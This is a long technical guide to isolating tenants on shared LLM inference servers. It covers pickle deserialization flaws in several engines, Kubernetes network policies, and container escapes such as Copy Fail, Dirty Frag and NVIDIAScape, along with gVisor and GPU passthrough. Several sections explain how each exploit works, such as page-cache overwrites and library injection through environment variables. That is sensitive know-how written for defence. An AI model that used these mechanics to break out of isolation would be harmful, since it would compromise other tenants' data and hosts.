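A port can also be more open than the operator intended. vLLM's `--kv-ip` setting was supposed to restrict KV-cache transfers to a private address. OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv* explains that PyTorch used this address only for outgoing connections and accepted incoming ones on every network interface. PyTorch's developers said the behaviour was intentional, so vLLM added a workaround. PyTorch's coordination service still listens on every interface by default, even when vLLM runs on a single machine, as in the example.

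### How a message can run code

To send a Python object over a network, a program turns it into bytes, and the receiver turns the bytes back into an object, a step called deserialization. Pickle, the format that makes some model files dangerous, stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, which can include function calls. An attacker can include a call that runs operating-system commands, and the receiver will execute it during deserialization, before it has a finished object to check.

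LMDeploy, another inference engine, checked whether each message was of the expected type only after pickle had decoded it, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*. That was too late, because pickle can run code from a message while decoding it. Formats such as JSON avoid this problem because they contain only data, like text, numbers and lists.

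### One unsafe pattern in many engines

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack decoded pickled messages from an unauthenticated ZeroMQ socket. ZeroMQ is a messaging library, and its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied code between some of these projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed code from both projects.

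Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to production inference systems, but many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total isn't a count of vulnerable model servers.

The projects responded differently. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to MessagePack, a compact binary format. NVIDIA required each message to include an HMAC, a code that only someone with a shared key can compute. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the old V0 engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advised anyone still running it across several machines to use a secure network. Oligo Security nevertheless lists vLLM's flaw as fixed because vLLM had moved to a new engine, V1.

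The same flaw kept appearing in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes it in KTransformers up to version 0.5.3, where the scheduler accepted pickled messages on every network interface. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) recorded it in an SGLang backup feature. Orca Security reported two more cases in SGLang, and the maintainers hadn't responded when it published them. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) records the flaw in LightLLM, which used WebSocket connections, so a search of the code for ZeroMQ calls would have missed it.

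### LMCache and llama.cpp

LMCache's cache server used MessagePack but passed one special type of data to pickle for decoding. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed that an attacker could use a single message containing this type of data to run any code on the server without logging in. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that no fixed version existed that day. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, had been in every stable release since October 2025, and the vulnerable process ran as root in the project's official images.

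There were probably far fewer exposed servers than installations. LMCache opens the port only when it runs as a separate server, and by default that server accepts connections only from its own machine. But the project's Kubernetes example made the server listen on every interface, so anyone who copied it exposed their server to the rest of the cluster.

By 16 October LMCache had fixed the flaw in version 0.5.6, which accepts only a fixed list of data types and no longer uses pickle for these messages. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), the new release also runs its containers without root and keeps its example servers off the network. It changes the message format too, so a company should probably upgrade the cache server and all the engines connected to it at the same time. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six more reports, including one that outsiders could read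 different tenants' cached data. LMCache's maintainers hadn't confirmed any of them when The Hacker News published its article.

Replacing pickle doesn't make a port safe if the code behind it has other errors. llama.cpp is an inference engine written in C and C++, and its optional RPC server lets several machines share one model. The server listens on port 50052 and has no authentication. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a flaw that VulnCheck disclosed on 26 November. When a client asks the server to copy data into an empty tensor (an array with no elements), the server skips its bounds check and can write outside the intended memory. An attacker can use this to crash the server or run code.

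The project had released the fix, build b12658, two days before the disclosure. As of late November, nobody had reported attacks or published an exploit. But this was the third critical flaw in the RPC server in about five weeks. An earlier one, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, also arose because a special value made the server skip its bounds checks. The project's documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warns users never to run it on an open network, so an operator who needs the feature should expect more flaws and keep the port private even after patching.

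### Flaws that ordinary requests can trigger

Other flaws are in the code that handles customers' requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes how a negative number in one field of a request could corrupt the memory of llama.cpp's main server. In vLLM before version 0.30.0, a malformed `cache_salt`, the secret value that keeps tenants' caches apart, could crash the engine when the engine was connected to LMCache's separate server.

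*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, presents GRIEF, a fuzzer for inference servers. A fuzzer sends a program many varied inputs and watches for failures. GRIEF looks for flaws that can be triggered without malformed data. Most fuzzers vary one input at a time, but GRIEF varies a trace, which is a timed list of valid requests, cancellations and disconnections from several clients. It shifts the timing, adds or removes events, and joins parts of different traces. It keeps the traces that put the server under unusual strain, judging by response times, memory use and KV cache activity.

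A correctly working server can give slightly different answers to the same prompt, so GRIEF replays each suspicious trace under controlled conditions. If an answer changes, it finds the first token that differs and calculates

Δ = log P(replayed token) − log P(original token),

using the probabilities from the replay. GRIEF dismisses the difference as harmless if the original token was among the likeliest candidates and Δ is below a small threshold. Otherwise it treats the change as evidence of a fault in the server.

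The researchers tested vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each with a small Qwen model. They found 15 potential vulnerabilities. The engines' developers confirmed 10, and two received CVEs. The paper breaks down only 13 of the 15 by type: seven, all confirmed by developers, corrupted data or broke the separation between requests, four slowed down other users, and two crashed the server.

One of these, CVE-2026-7141, made the server reuse stale KV-cache data in another user's request. When the researchers tested it on mathematics problems, the victims' answers were fluent and well formatted, but some were wrong, and the server reported no error. Three unrelated attack prompts produced identical corrupted answers, so the attacker could corrupt an answer but apparently couldn't choose what it said.

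In another test, one client nearly stopped a vLLM server from serving eight others by repeatedly sending the same valid request, one at a time. Before the attack, the median wait for a first token was 12.1 milliseconds. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Service returned to normal when the attack stopped.

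The SGLang crash involved LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. GRIEF found it in about two minutes. The trace contained 53 events, each acceptable on its own, and replaying it crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

These cases show what a paying customer could do to other customers, but not how often it happens. The researchers chose them to represent the three groups, and the crash requires a particular mix of adapters and memory pressure. The server wasn't overloaded beforehand, so extra hardware probably wouldn't prevent these failures.

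This table gives the known patch status of the main flaws:

| Flaw | How an attacker reaches it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Cache server's port | Fixed in 0.5.6 |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | RPC port | Fixed in b12658 |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137057 (server hangs) | Ordinary request | Fixed in b12604 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-105756 (`cache_salt`) | Ordinary request | Fixed in 0.30.0 |
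| vLLM's V0 engine, CVE-2025-30165 | Connection between machines | Not fixed, but V1 is unaffected |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-76850 | Request that makes the server connect to the attacker | Fixed in 0.16.0 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | Ports for multimodal generation and disaggregated serving | No official patch at disclosure |

### How Kubernetes network policies work

A network policy uses labels to select the pods it applies to. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod accepts all inbound connections until a policy selects it and includes `Ingress` among its types. After that, the pod accepts only connections from its own node and those that a policy allows. Outbound connections work the same way under the type `Egress`. The two directions are independent, so a pod with only an inbound policy can still connect to anything.

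A pod accepts any connection that at least one of the network policies applied to it allows. If one policy allows connections from the reverse proxy and another allows them from a monitoring tool, the pod accepts both. A standard network policy can't block what another allows, so a single careless policy can undo a strict one.

Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes* explains that for one pod to connect to another, the sender's outbound rules and the receiver's inbound rules must both allow the connection. Replies to an allowed connection need no separate rule.

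### A policy for the example company

Suppose that the company's vLLM pods have the label `app: vllm`, and that its reverse proxy runs in the same Kubernetes namespace with the label `app: gateway`. This policy restricts the vLLM pods:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: vllm
  namespace: model-team
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: vllm
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
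  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: gateway
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8000
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: vllm
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: vllm
```

The first inbound rule lets the reverse proxy connect to port 8000 and no other port. A `podSelector` on its own matches only pods in the policy's namespace, so the other team can't gain access by labeling one of its pods `app: gateway`, but anyone who can create pods in the model team's namespace could gain access that way.

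The second inbound rule and the outbound rule let vLLM pods connect to one another. The company needs these rules only if it spreads a model over several pods. When all eight workers run in one pod, their traffic stays inside that pod and the policy doesn't affect it. In that case the company should delete the second inbound rule and replace the outbound rule with `egress: []`, which allows no outbound connections. If the company does need the rules, it should add port numbers to them where vLLM lets it fix the ports. Without port numbers, an attacker who takes over one vLLM pod can reach every port on the others.

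Because the policy lists no other destinations, it blocks the internet, the other team's services and the cloud metadata address, 169.254.169.254. If the company later allows general internet access, it has to exclude that address in the new rule.

The policy will break some features. vLLM can no longer download images from links, so customers have to include the image in the request. A company that wants to keep links can allow outbound web traffic and use vLLM's `--allowed-media-domains` option to list the sites it trusts. It should also set `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0`, so that a trusted site can't redirect the server elsewhere. Downloads from Hugging Face stop too, but the example doesn't need them because the weights are already on a volume. Monitoring tools that collect statistics from port 8000 need their own inbound rule.

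### What the policy stops

An attacker who had broken into the other team's web application could no longer connect to PyTorch's ports in the vLLM pod. If the company ran LMCache as a separate server, it could similarly allow only vLLM pods to reach the vulnerable port. In October, this would have blocked attacks from most of the cluster during the days without a patch. JFrog warned that any machine that could still connect could run code, so the upgrade remained urgent.

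Outbound rules matter even for flaws that begin with an inbound request. In the LMDeploy flaw, the attacker sends a request containing a network address, and the engine connects to that address and unpickles what it receives, as HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* explains. The outbound rule would have blocked that connection even if the request had come through the reverse proxy, which the inbound rule allows. Outbound rules also make it harder for an intruder to download tools or join a cryptocurrency mining pool.

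### What the policy can't stop

A network policy filters traffic by address and port and doesn't examine the content of requests. It would have allowed every attack in the GRIEF study, because the requests were valid and came through port 8000. It also can't block a single path on that port. vLLM answers prompts at `/invocations` without requiring the API key, so the reverse proxy has to block that path. The proxy can also limit how many requests each customer sends, and vLLM's developers recommend lowering the maximum number of answers per request from the default of 16,384 to a figure such as 64 or 128. These limits might not stop the slowdown that GRIEF found, since that attack sent only one request at a time.

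An attacker who runs code through port 8000 can also send stolen data back in the server's replies, which need no outbound rule. The reverse proxy can have flaws too. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports two in the LiteLLM gateway. An attacker who takes over the proxy can send vLLM any request.

Some clusters don't enforce network policies, because enforcement depends on the network plugin, the software that connects pods. If the plugin doesn't support policies, Kubernetes still accepts them, but they have no effect. The company should test the policy by trying to connect to port 8000 from one of the other team's pods. It should also try to reach the metadata address from the vLLM pod. Some clouds handle metadata requests on the node, and traffic between a pod and its own node is always allowed, so the policy may not block them.

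The same exception weakens the policy's protection against other pods on the same machine. The setting `hostNetwork` makes a pod use its node's network directly, and most plugins can't distinguish such a pod's traffic from the node's own. If the other team ran its web application with `hostNetwork` on the shared node, an intruder in that application could still reach vLLM's internal ports. If vLLM itself used `hostNetwork`, most plugins would ignore the policy for it, and even a port that accepts only local connections would be open to other `hostNetwork` pods on the machine. The company should forbid the setting for ordinary workloads.

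Name lookups can leak data. The policy above blocks them, but a company that uses names to find other servers has to allow connections to the cluster's DNS server, which translates names into addresses. An intruder can then look up a made-up name that contains stolen data, under a domain the intruder owns. The DNS server passes the lookup to the intruder's name server, even though the vLLM pod never connects to the internet. Limiting the vLLM pods to a DNS server that answers only for internal names prevents this.

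Fast GPU networks usually bypass network policies too. Clusters that spread a model over several machines often use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which network cards copy data directly between the machines' memories. This traffic doesn't go through the part of the Linux kernel where most plugins apply their rules. If tenants share such a network, the operator has to separate them in the network equipment or give each tenant its own network. The example company has only one GPU machine, so it can leave RDMA devices out of its pods.

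## What containers isolate, and how a shared kernel or GPU toolkit breaks it

Even with strict network rules, the example company's vLLM container and the other team's web application share a Linux kernel, which keeps them apart. An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel, or in one of the root-level programs that prepare containers, can get past that separation without opening a network connection. Copy Fail, which became public in April 2026, is a kernel flaw. NVIDIAScape, from July 2025, is a flaw in one of those root-level programs, the software that gives containers access to GPUs.

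### How Linux restricts a container

Linux restricts a container in several independent ways. Namespaces limit what its processes can see. The manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, which cover process IDs, mounted file systems, network devices and ports, user IDs, hostnames, message queues, clocks and control groups. The vLLM container has its own process and mount namespaces, so it can't list the web application's processes or browse its files. All containers on the machine share any part of the kernel that has no namespace type.

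Control groups limit how much processor time and memory a container can use. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* explains that the system slows down or kills a container that exceeds its limit, depending on the resource. These limits stop the other team's data-processing job from using up the memory that vLLM needs, but they don't keep data private.

Capabilities divide root's powers into categories, so a container can have one without the others. CAP_NET_ADMIN allows a process to change network settings, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN allows it to mount file systems, among many other things. Container runtimes, the programs that start containers, grant only some capabilities by default. A vLLM server that listens on port 8000 probably needs none of them.

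Seccomp filters the system calls a process can make. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls, including those that load kernel modules and those used by io_uring, a fast input and output interface whose flaws have let attackers break out of containers. Every call the filter allows still runs code in the shared kernel, and Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers* warns that attackers can exploit kernel flaws through allowed calls. On a GPU server, the filter has to allow the calls that carry CUDA's requests to the NVIDIA driver, so it does little to protect the driver.

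AppArmor and SELinux are kernel security modules that check actions such as opening a file or creating a socket. Most Linux distributions include one or the other. The `privileged` setting overrides both modules and the seccomp filter, and gives the container every capability.

Normally, root inside a container is also root to the kernel, so a process that escapes has root's powers over the host. A user namespace maps the container's root to an ordinary, unprivileged user ID on the host, and any capabilities the container has then apply only to its own resources. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that user namespaces were stable in version 1.36. An operator turns them on for a pod with `hostUsers: false`. Early versions had to change the owner of every file on a pod's volumes, which was very slow for large volumes. The kernel now translates ownership when it mounts the volume, so a large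 volume of model weights doesn't delay the pod.

### Kubernetes namespaces and the Pod Security Standards

Kubernetes namespaces let two teams use the same name for different objects, but they exist only in the cluster's management software, not in the kernel. Two pods in different Kubernetes namespaces can run on the same node, where only the Linux restrictions separate them.

A Kubernetes namespace can still help indirectly, because an administrator can set the minimum restrictions for all the pods in it. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels, and a built-in admission controller can reject any pod that doesn't meet the chosen one. The main differences are:

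| Setting | Privileged | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `privileged` containers | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Using the host's network or process namespace | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Mounting the host's directories | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Extra capabilities | Any | Any from a list of 13 | Only the one for opening low-numbered ports |
| Running as root | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
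| Gaining new privileges while running | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Seccomp filter | Optional | Optional, but the pod can't explicitly turn it off | Required |

Baseline accepts a pod that doesn't mention seccomp, and depending on the node's settings, that pod may run with no seccomp filter. Restricted requires the pod to name a filter.

The company's vLLM pod should be able to meet the Restricted level, because it can use the image's unprivileged account and permitted volume types for weights and temporary files. Both Baseline and Restricted would reject pods with the settings in vLLM's Docker commands for AMD and Intel GPUs, because one command turns off seccomp and the other uses `privileged`. Both levels also forbid `hostNetwork`, which undermines network policies. The software that installs GPU drivers on the nodes needs the Privileged level, so it belongs in a separate Kubernetes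 namespace where ordinary users can't create pods.

### Copy Fail

When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps the contents in an area of main memory called the page cache and answers later reads from there. No namespace type covers the page cache, so all the containers on a node share it.

Container runtimes store each image layer only once per node to save space. Containers whose images include the same layer therefore read the same files on disk, and usually the same cached copies in memory, even if the images have different names and publishers. For example, if the company's vLLM image and the other team's web application use the same build of Ubuntu, they share its system libraries.

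This sharing is normally safe. When a container changes a file from an image layer, the kernel first makes a private copy in that container's own writable layer. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let an attacker skip that step. Linux allows ordinary programs to use the kernel's encryption routines through a special socket, AF_ALG. In 2017, kernel developers made some of these routines work in place, using the same memory for input and output to avoid copying data. A program could pass memory from a file's page cache to the kernel, and one routine would then write four bytes there as if it were scratch space. The program needed only read permission for the file, and it could repeat the process to change any number of bytes.

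The security company Theori disclosed the flaw on 29 April 2026. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*, Theori's AI tool, Xint Code, found it after about an hour of scanning the kernel's encryption code. Xint Code's *Copy Fail* reports that the same 732-byte script gave an ordinary user root privileges on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE. Unlike many kernel exploits, the script did not depend on precise timing or on the exact kernel version.

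*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) showed how the flaw lets code in one container affect another. One pod ran the public Python image, and another ran a mock payments service built on that image. Code in the Python pod altered the cached copy of a Python module, and the payments service would run the altered code the next time it loaded that module.

An attacker can arrange to share an image layer with the victim. If they can create pods in one Kubernetes namespace, they can start a pod from the victim's base image and request that it run on the victim's node. They need enough information to work out which image and node the victim uses, but no permissions in the victim's namespace.

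Im also demonstrated an escape from a container to its host, a node in Amazon's hosted Kubernetes service. To save memory, runC, the program that creates containers, gives each container read-only access to the host's copy of runC. If an attacker alters that file in the page cache, the altered program runs as root on the host the next time the host uses runC, for example to start another container.

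Stripping down the host's operating system doesn't prevent this kind of attack. In *copy.fail*, the blogger obormot worked through an escape on Talos Linux, an operating system for Kubernetes with no shell, no remote login and a read-only root file system. Every Talos node runs kube-proxy, a privileged pod that manages network rules and calls a program named nft every few seconds. An unprivileged pod whose image shared the layer containing nft could alter the cached copy of nft and wait for kube-proxy to run it. The attacker's code would then run with kube-proxy's privileges, which are enough to read and change the host's files. Talos's developers fixed the problem by updating the kernel in versions 1.12.7 and 1.13.0.

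Companies often build their applications and monitoring tools on a few standard base images, because that makes patching easier. obormot points out that this also creates the shared layers the attack needs, and that privileged monitoring tools make good targets.

GPU containers probably share more than image layers. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit mounts the host's driver libraries into each of them, so two GPU containers with entirely different images could still read the same cached driver files. Model weights could be vulnerable too. If several vLLM pods on one node load weights from the same local volume, an intruder in one pod could alter the weights that another loads, even if both pods mount the volume read-only.

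### What detected or stopped it

Copy Fail changes only the copy of a file held in memory. The files on disk and in the registry stay the same, so the image keeps its digest and its signature remains valid. According to Im, registry scanners such as Trivy, disk scanners and tools that monitor files for changes cannot detect the attack. A scan of the host could still show that its kernel was vulnerable, but not that anyone had used the flaw. Restarting the machine clears the altered copy and destroys the evidence.

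Security software that checks the memory of running processes could in principle detect the altered code. Software that monitors for unusual new processes might detect what an attacker does afterwards, but not the change itself.

Im lists three ways to stop the attack: patching the kernel, blocking AF_ALG sockets with seccomp, and running each pod on a separate kernel, as gVisor and Kata Containers do. Most software doesn't need AF_ALG, so blocking it affects few programs. Xint Code recommends blocking it for untrusted containers even after patching.

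Blocking AF_ALG sockets proved harder than Im's list suggests. Programs usually create a socket with the `socket` system call, and seccomp can read the type of socket from its arguments. An older call, `socketcall`, passes a memory address instead, and seccomp can't read what is stored there. Docker Engine 29.4.2 blocked `socketcall` completely, which cut off network access for many 32-bit programs (Docker, 2026). Version 29.4.3 allowed the call again and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux. These modules check each socket as the kernel creates it, so they can refuse AF_ALG whichever call the program used. On a host where neither module is active, an attacker can still open an AF_ALG socket with `socketcall`.

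Years earlier, Moby's *Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile*, a change to Docker's open-source code, had blocked all rarely used socket types because they were less likely to have been properly audited. These would have included AF_ALG. Cormack's *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* then withdrew the change because programs could get around it with `socketcall`. Even an imperfect block would have made Copy Fail somewhat harder to exploit in 2026.

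Updating Docker may not help the example company, because its Kubernetes nodes may use another runtime, such as containerd or CRI-O, which has its own default filter. The company has to find out which filter its pods use and test whether a pod can create an AF_ALG socket.

The complete fix is a new kernel. The kernel's developers merged the fix on 1 April, four weeks before the disclosure, but on 27 May Docker reported that Ubuntu still hadn't shipped it. Installing a new kernel usually requires a restart, which interrupts both teams' work because the company has only one GPU machine.

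### Dirty Frag and later kernel flaws

On 7 May, eight days after the Copy Fail disclosure, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, a combination of two more flaws that let a program write to the page cache. One (CVE-2026-43284) is in the kernel's code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the other (CVE-2026-43500) is in its code for RxRPC, a protocol for network file systems. Kim (2026) explains in *dirtyfrag* that the embargo had already been broken, so the details became public before any distribution had a patch. Some administrators had protected their machines from Copy Fail by disabling the kernel module that contained it. Those machines were still vulnerable to Dirty Frag, which doesn't use that module.

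The IPsec flaw also shows a drawback of user namespaces. An attacker must be able to create a namespace to exploit the flaw, and since Linux 3.8, any process can create a user namespace without special privileges. Inside that namespace, the process gains powers that expose more of the kernel's code. Ubuntu sometimes blocks the creation of user namespaces, and so does Docker's default seccomp filter. But the RxRPC flaw doesn't require a new namespace, and Ubuntu loads the RxRPC module by default. By combining the two flaws, Kim could get root privileges on every major distribution tested.

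More flaws of this type followed. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026) describes Fragnesia, published in May, in which the kernel fails to track that some network data is stored in cached file pages and then decrypts it in place. Intruder's *CVE-2026-53266* (2026) describes a flaw from June that can also alter cached files, but only if the attacker can configure certain firewall rules. obormot traces the pattern to Dirty COW in 2016 and Dirty Pipe in 2022. Developers fixed each flaw after it was discovered but left the page cache shared between all containers.

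Attackers can also escape containers through kernel flaws unrelated to the page cache. *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) describes CVE-2026-80521, a memory error in the kernel's code for Unix sockets, which programs use to communicate within one machine. The kernel's developers fixed it on 6 August. When the security company DepthFirst published a working exploit on 22 September, Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04 still had no patch, though no attacks had been confirmed. Operators can block AF_ALG without much trouble, but blocking Unix sockets would break much ordinary software.

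### NVIDIAScape

NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266) came from the hooks that the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs as root on the host to give a container its GPUs, so it didn't require a kernel flaw. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of these hooks ran at a stage where, by default, hooks inherit environment variables from the container's image.

That was dangerous because Linux has a standard environment variable that makes a program load an extra library when it starts. The hook's working directory was also the container's file system, so a malicious image could set the variable and supply the library, and the attacker's code would run as root on the host. Wiz's researchers needed only a three-line Dockerfile to do this.

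NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July 2025, two months after Wiz reported the flaw through the Pwn2Own hacking contest. The affected versions were:

- **Container Toolkit:** all versions up to 1.17.7, although versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only when they used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer method of describing devices to a runtime. Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw.
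- **GPU Operator:** all versions up to 25.3.1, according to Wiz. But Wiz's instructions for adding the fixed toolkit to an old Operator are for versions before 25.3.1, which suggests that 25.3.1 may already include the fix. The safest check is the version of the toolkit itself on each node.

Administrators who couldn't upgrade could turn off the `enable-cuda-compat` hook, but only in the toolkit's or the Operator's configuration, because no setting in the pod controls it.

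To exploit NVIDIAScape, an attacker has to get a malicious image onto the node. An intruder who has only broken into a running container can't use it, because the hook has already finished. Wiz considers the flaw most dangerous for cloud services that let customers run their own images on shared GPU machines, where one customer could take over the host and read the others' data and models. Its researchers had already used similar container escapes to reach customer data at two such services, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

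For the same reason, common rules for setting patch deadlines can give the flaw too low a priority. CISA's July 2025 assessment, recorded in GCVE (2025), found no known exploitation, judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack, and rated its technical impact as total. With those ratings, CISA's table of deadlines would let an operator wait until the next scheduled upgrade to patch a machine that isn't exposed to the public internet. But Wiz warns that internet exposure is irrelevant here because the attack arrives inside an image. A company that runs other people's images on its GPU nodes should patch much sooner.

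### Other flaws in the NVIDIA toolkit

The toolkit had other serious flaws, both before and after NVIDIAScape. Several of them are time-of-check to time-of-use race conditions, in which a program checks that something, such as a file path, is safe, and an attacker changes it before the program uses it. These errors are especially dangerous in a program that runs as root and handles files from an untrusted image.

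The vulnerability database AVID lists CVE-2024-0132, a race condition in NVIDIA Container Toolkit versions up to 1.16.1 that let a specially made image access the host's file system. It didn't affect containers that used the Container Device Interface (CDI). Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* describes a second flaw with the same cause and effect, and links to reports that NVIDIA's patch for the first was incomplete.

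Another race condition, CVE-2026-24260, became public on 1 July 2026. It affects toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1, and could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates its severity at 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists toolkit version 1.19.1 as the fix. In mid-November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* still listed no evidence of attacks. A company that had upgraded to 1.17.8 because of NVIDIAScape, and had not updated the toolkit since, would have been vulnerable to this new flaw.

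Wiz and others have examined NVIDIA's software closely, so this record doesn't prove that the software is unusually poor. Setting up a container to use a GPU is also hard to do safely, because a root-level program has to read settings and files that an attacker may have written. Containers without a GPU don't need this step.

### What container settings can and can't prevent

Copy Fail was available to almost any container on an unpatched machine, whether or not it had a GPU, and the attacker could start from a break-in through an ordinary web application. NVIDIAScape affected only machines with the NVIDIA toolkit, and the attacker had to control an image. The two flaws therefore call for different defences:

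| Measure | Would it stop Copy Fail? | Would it stop NVIDIAScape? |
|---|---|---|
| Running without root or capabilities | No | No |
| Read-only container file system | No | No |
| Restricted Pod Security Standard | Only if the required seccomp filter blocks AF_ALG | No |
| Blocking AF_ALG with seccomp and AppArmor or SELinux | Yes | No |
| Accepting only approved images | No, if the attacker is already inside a pod | Yes, if the approved images are clean |
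| Patching the kernel | Yes | No |
| Patching the toolkit or turning off the hook | No | Yes |

Running without root didn't stop Copy Fail, because any user could create an AF_ALG socket. A read-only file system didn't stop it either, since the attack only had to read a file in the normal way. User namespaces didn't help, because they change a process's identity but leave the page cache shared.

Capability limits and seccomp filters didn't stop NVIDIAScape because they apply to the container's own program once it starts, and the hook ran before that. The Pod Security Standards don't cover environment variables, so a pod with the malicious image could have met every requirement of the Restricted level.

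The settings are still worth using, because they stop other attacks. CVE-2022-0185, an older kernel flaw, relied on the `unshare` system call, which the default seccomp filter blocks. User namespaces limit the damage from some escapes, because the process that gets out is not root on the host. On Talos, the attacker reached the host's files only because a neighbouring pod, kube-proxy, had the `privileged` setting, so the company should keep privileged pods off its GPU machine wherever it can.

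For the remaining risks, the company depends on measures outside the container. It should subscribe to security notices for the kernel and the NVIDIA toolkit, plan for the restarts that kernel updates require, limit who can create pods on the GPU machine, and refuse images from unapproved sources. These measures may be enough for two teams that broadly trust each other, but they protect less well against a hostile tenant, who may have weeks to use a public exploit before a distribution ships the patch. Wiz advises services with several tenants to assume that containers will fail and to add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) shows that virtual machines can fail too.

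## Sandboxes and virtual machines for GPU workloads

Copy Fail and NVIDIAScape were dangerous because containers have so little isolation from the host's kernel. Companies can strengthen that isolation in three ways. gVisor handles most system calls itself, in a process outside the kernel. Kata Containers gives each pod a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A company can also run a whole team's containers inside one full virtual machine.

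These designs differ in how they handle two things vLLM does at start-up. It opens a file of model weights with an ordinary system call. It also has CUDA reserve GPU memory through an `ioctl`, a system call that sends a command to a device driver. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles both calls, the second through its NVIDIA driver.

### gVisor

Under gVisor, the call to open the weights file goes to the Sentry, a process that implements Linux's system calls itself. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that the Sentry makes a separate call when it needs something from the host and never passes the original call on. A seccomp filter limits which calls the Sentry can make, so even an attacker who takes it over can't reach most of the flaws in the host's kernel.

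gVisor passes GPU commands to the real NVIDIA driver on the host instead of reimplementing the driver. A component called nvproxy copies each command's parameters into the Sentry's memory, adjusts any pointers and file references, and forwards the command. The seccomp filter allows only the driver commands that nvproxy supports, but nvproxy doesn't check which memory the GPU will then read or write.

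An attacker who uses ordinary system calls has to defeat the Sentry and then find a flaw in the few host calls that the filter allows, but one who knows of a flaw in a forwarded driver command can skip both steps, because the driver runs in the host's kernel. gVisor's developers acknowledge this and tell users to keep the driver updated. Outside Google's cloud, gVisor also relies on NVIDIA's container software to set up the GPU, so a company can't rely on it to stop a flaw like NVIDIAScape.

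An urgent NVIDIA driver patch may be unusable under gVisor until gVisor adds support for it. NVIDIA may change the layout of its driver commands in any release, so each version of gVisor accepts only specific driver versions, based on those that GKE offers. gVisor's developers also test only selected GPU models, though others of the same generation will probably work. nvproxy doesn't yet work with NVIDIA's device plugin, which tells Kubernetes what GPUs a node has, so clusters outside GKE may not be able to use nvproxy. It also leaves out the device files that MIG partitions need.

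These limits don't apply to a container without a GPU. The example company could run the other team's web application under gVisor and leave vLLM in an ordinary container. An intruder in the web application would then have to get through the Sentry to attack the shared kernel. Google Cloud recommends this kind of sandbox, or Kata Containers, for agents that run model-written code. Such code usually doesn't need a GPU either.

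### How a virtual machine takes control of a GPU

A virtual machine can't use the host's GPU driver, so the host has to hand over the device itself, which is called passthrough. Linux does this with a framework called VFIO. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* and NVIDIA's instructions for Kubernetes describe these steps:

1. An administrator, or NVIDIA's VFIO Manager, detaches the GPU from its normal driver on the host.
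2. The host attaches the GPU to `vfio-pci`, a driver that can't run computations on it but can give another program control of it.
3. QEMU, the program that provides the virtual machine's hardware, opens the device and registers the virtual machine's memory with the IOMMU.
4. The virtual machine starts, finds what looks like a physical GPU and loads the NVIDIA driver.

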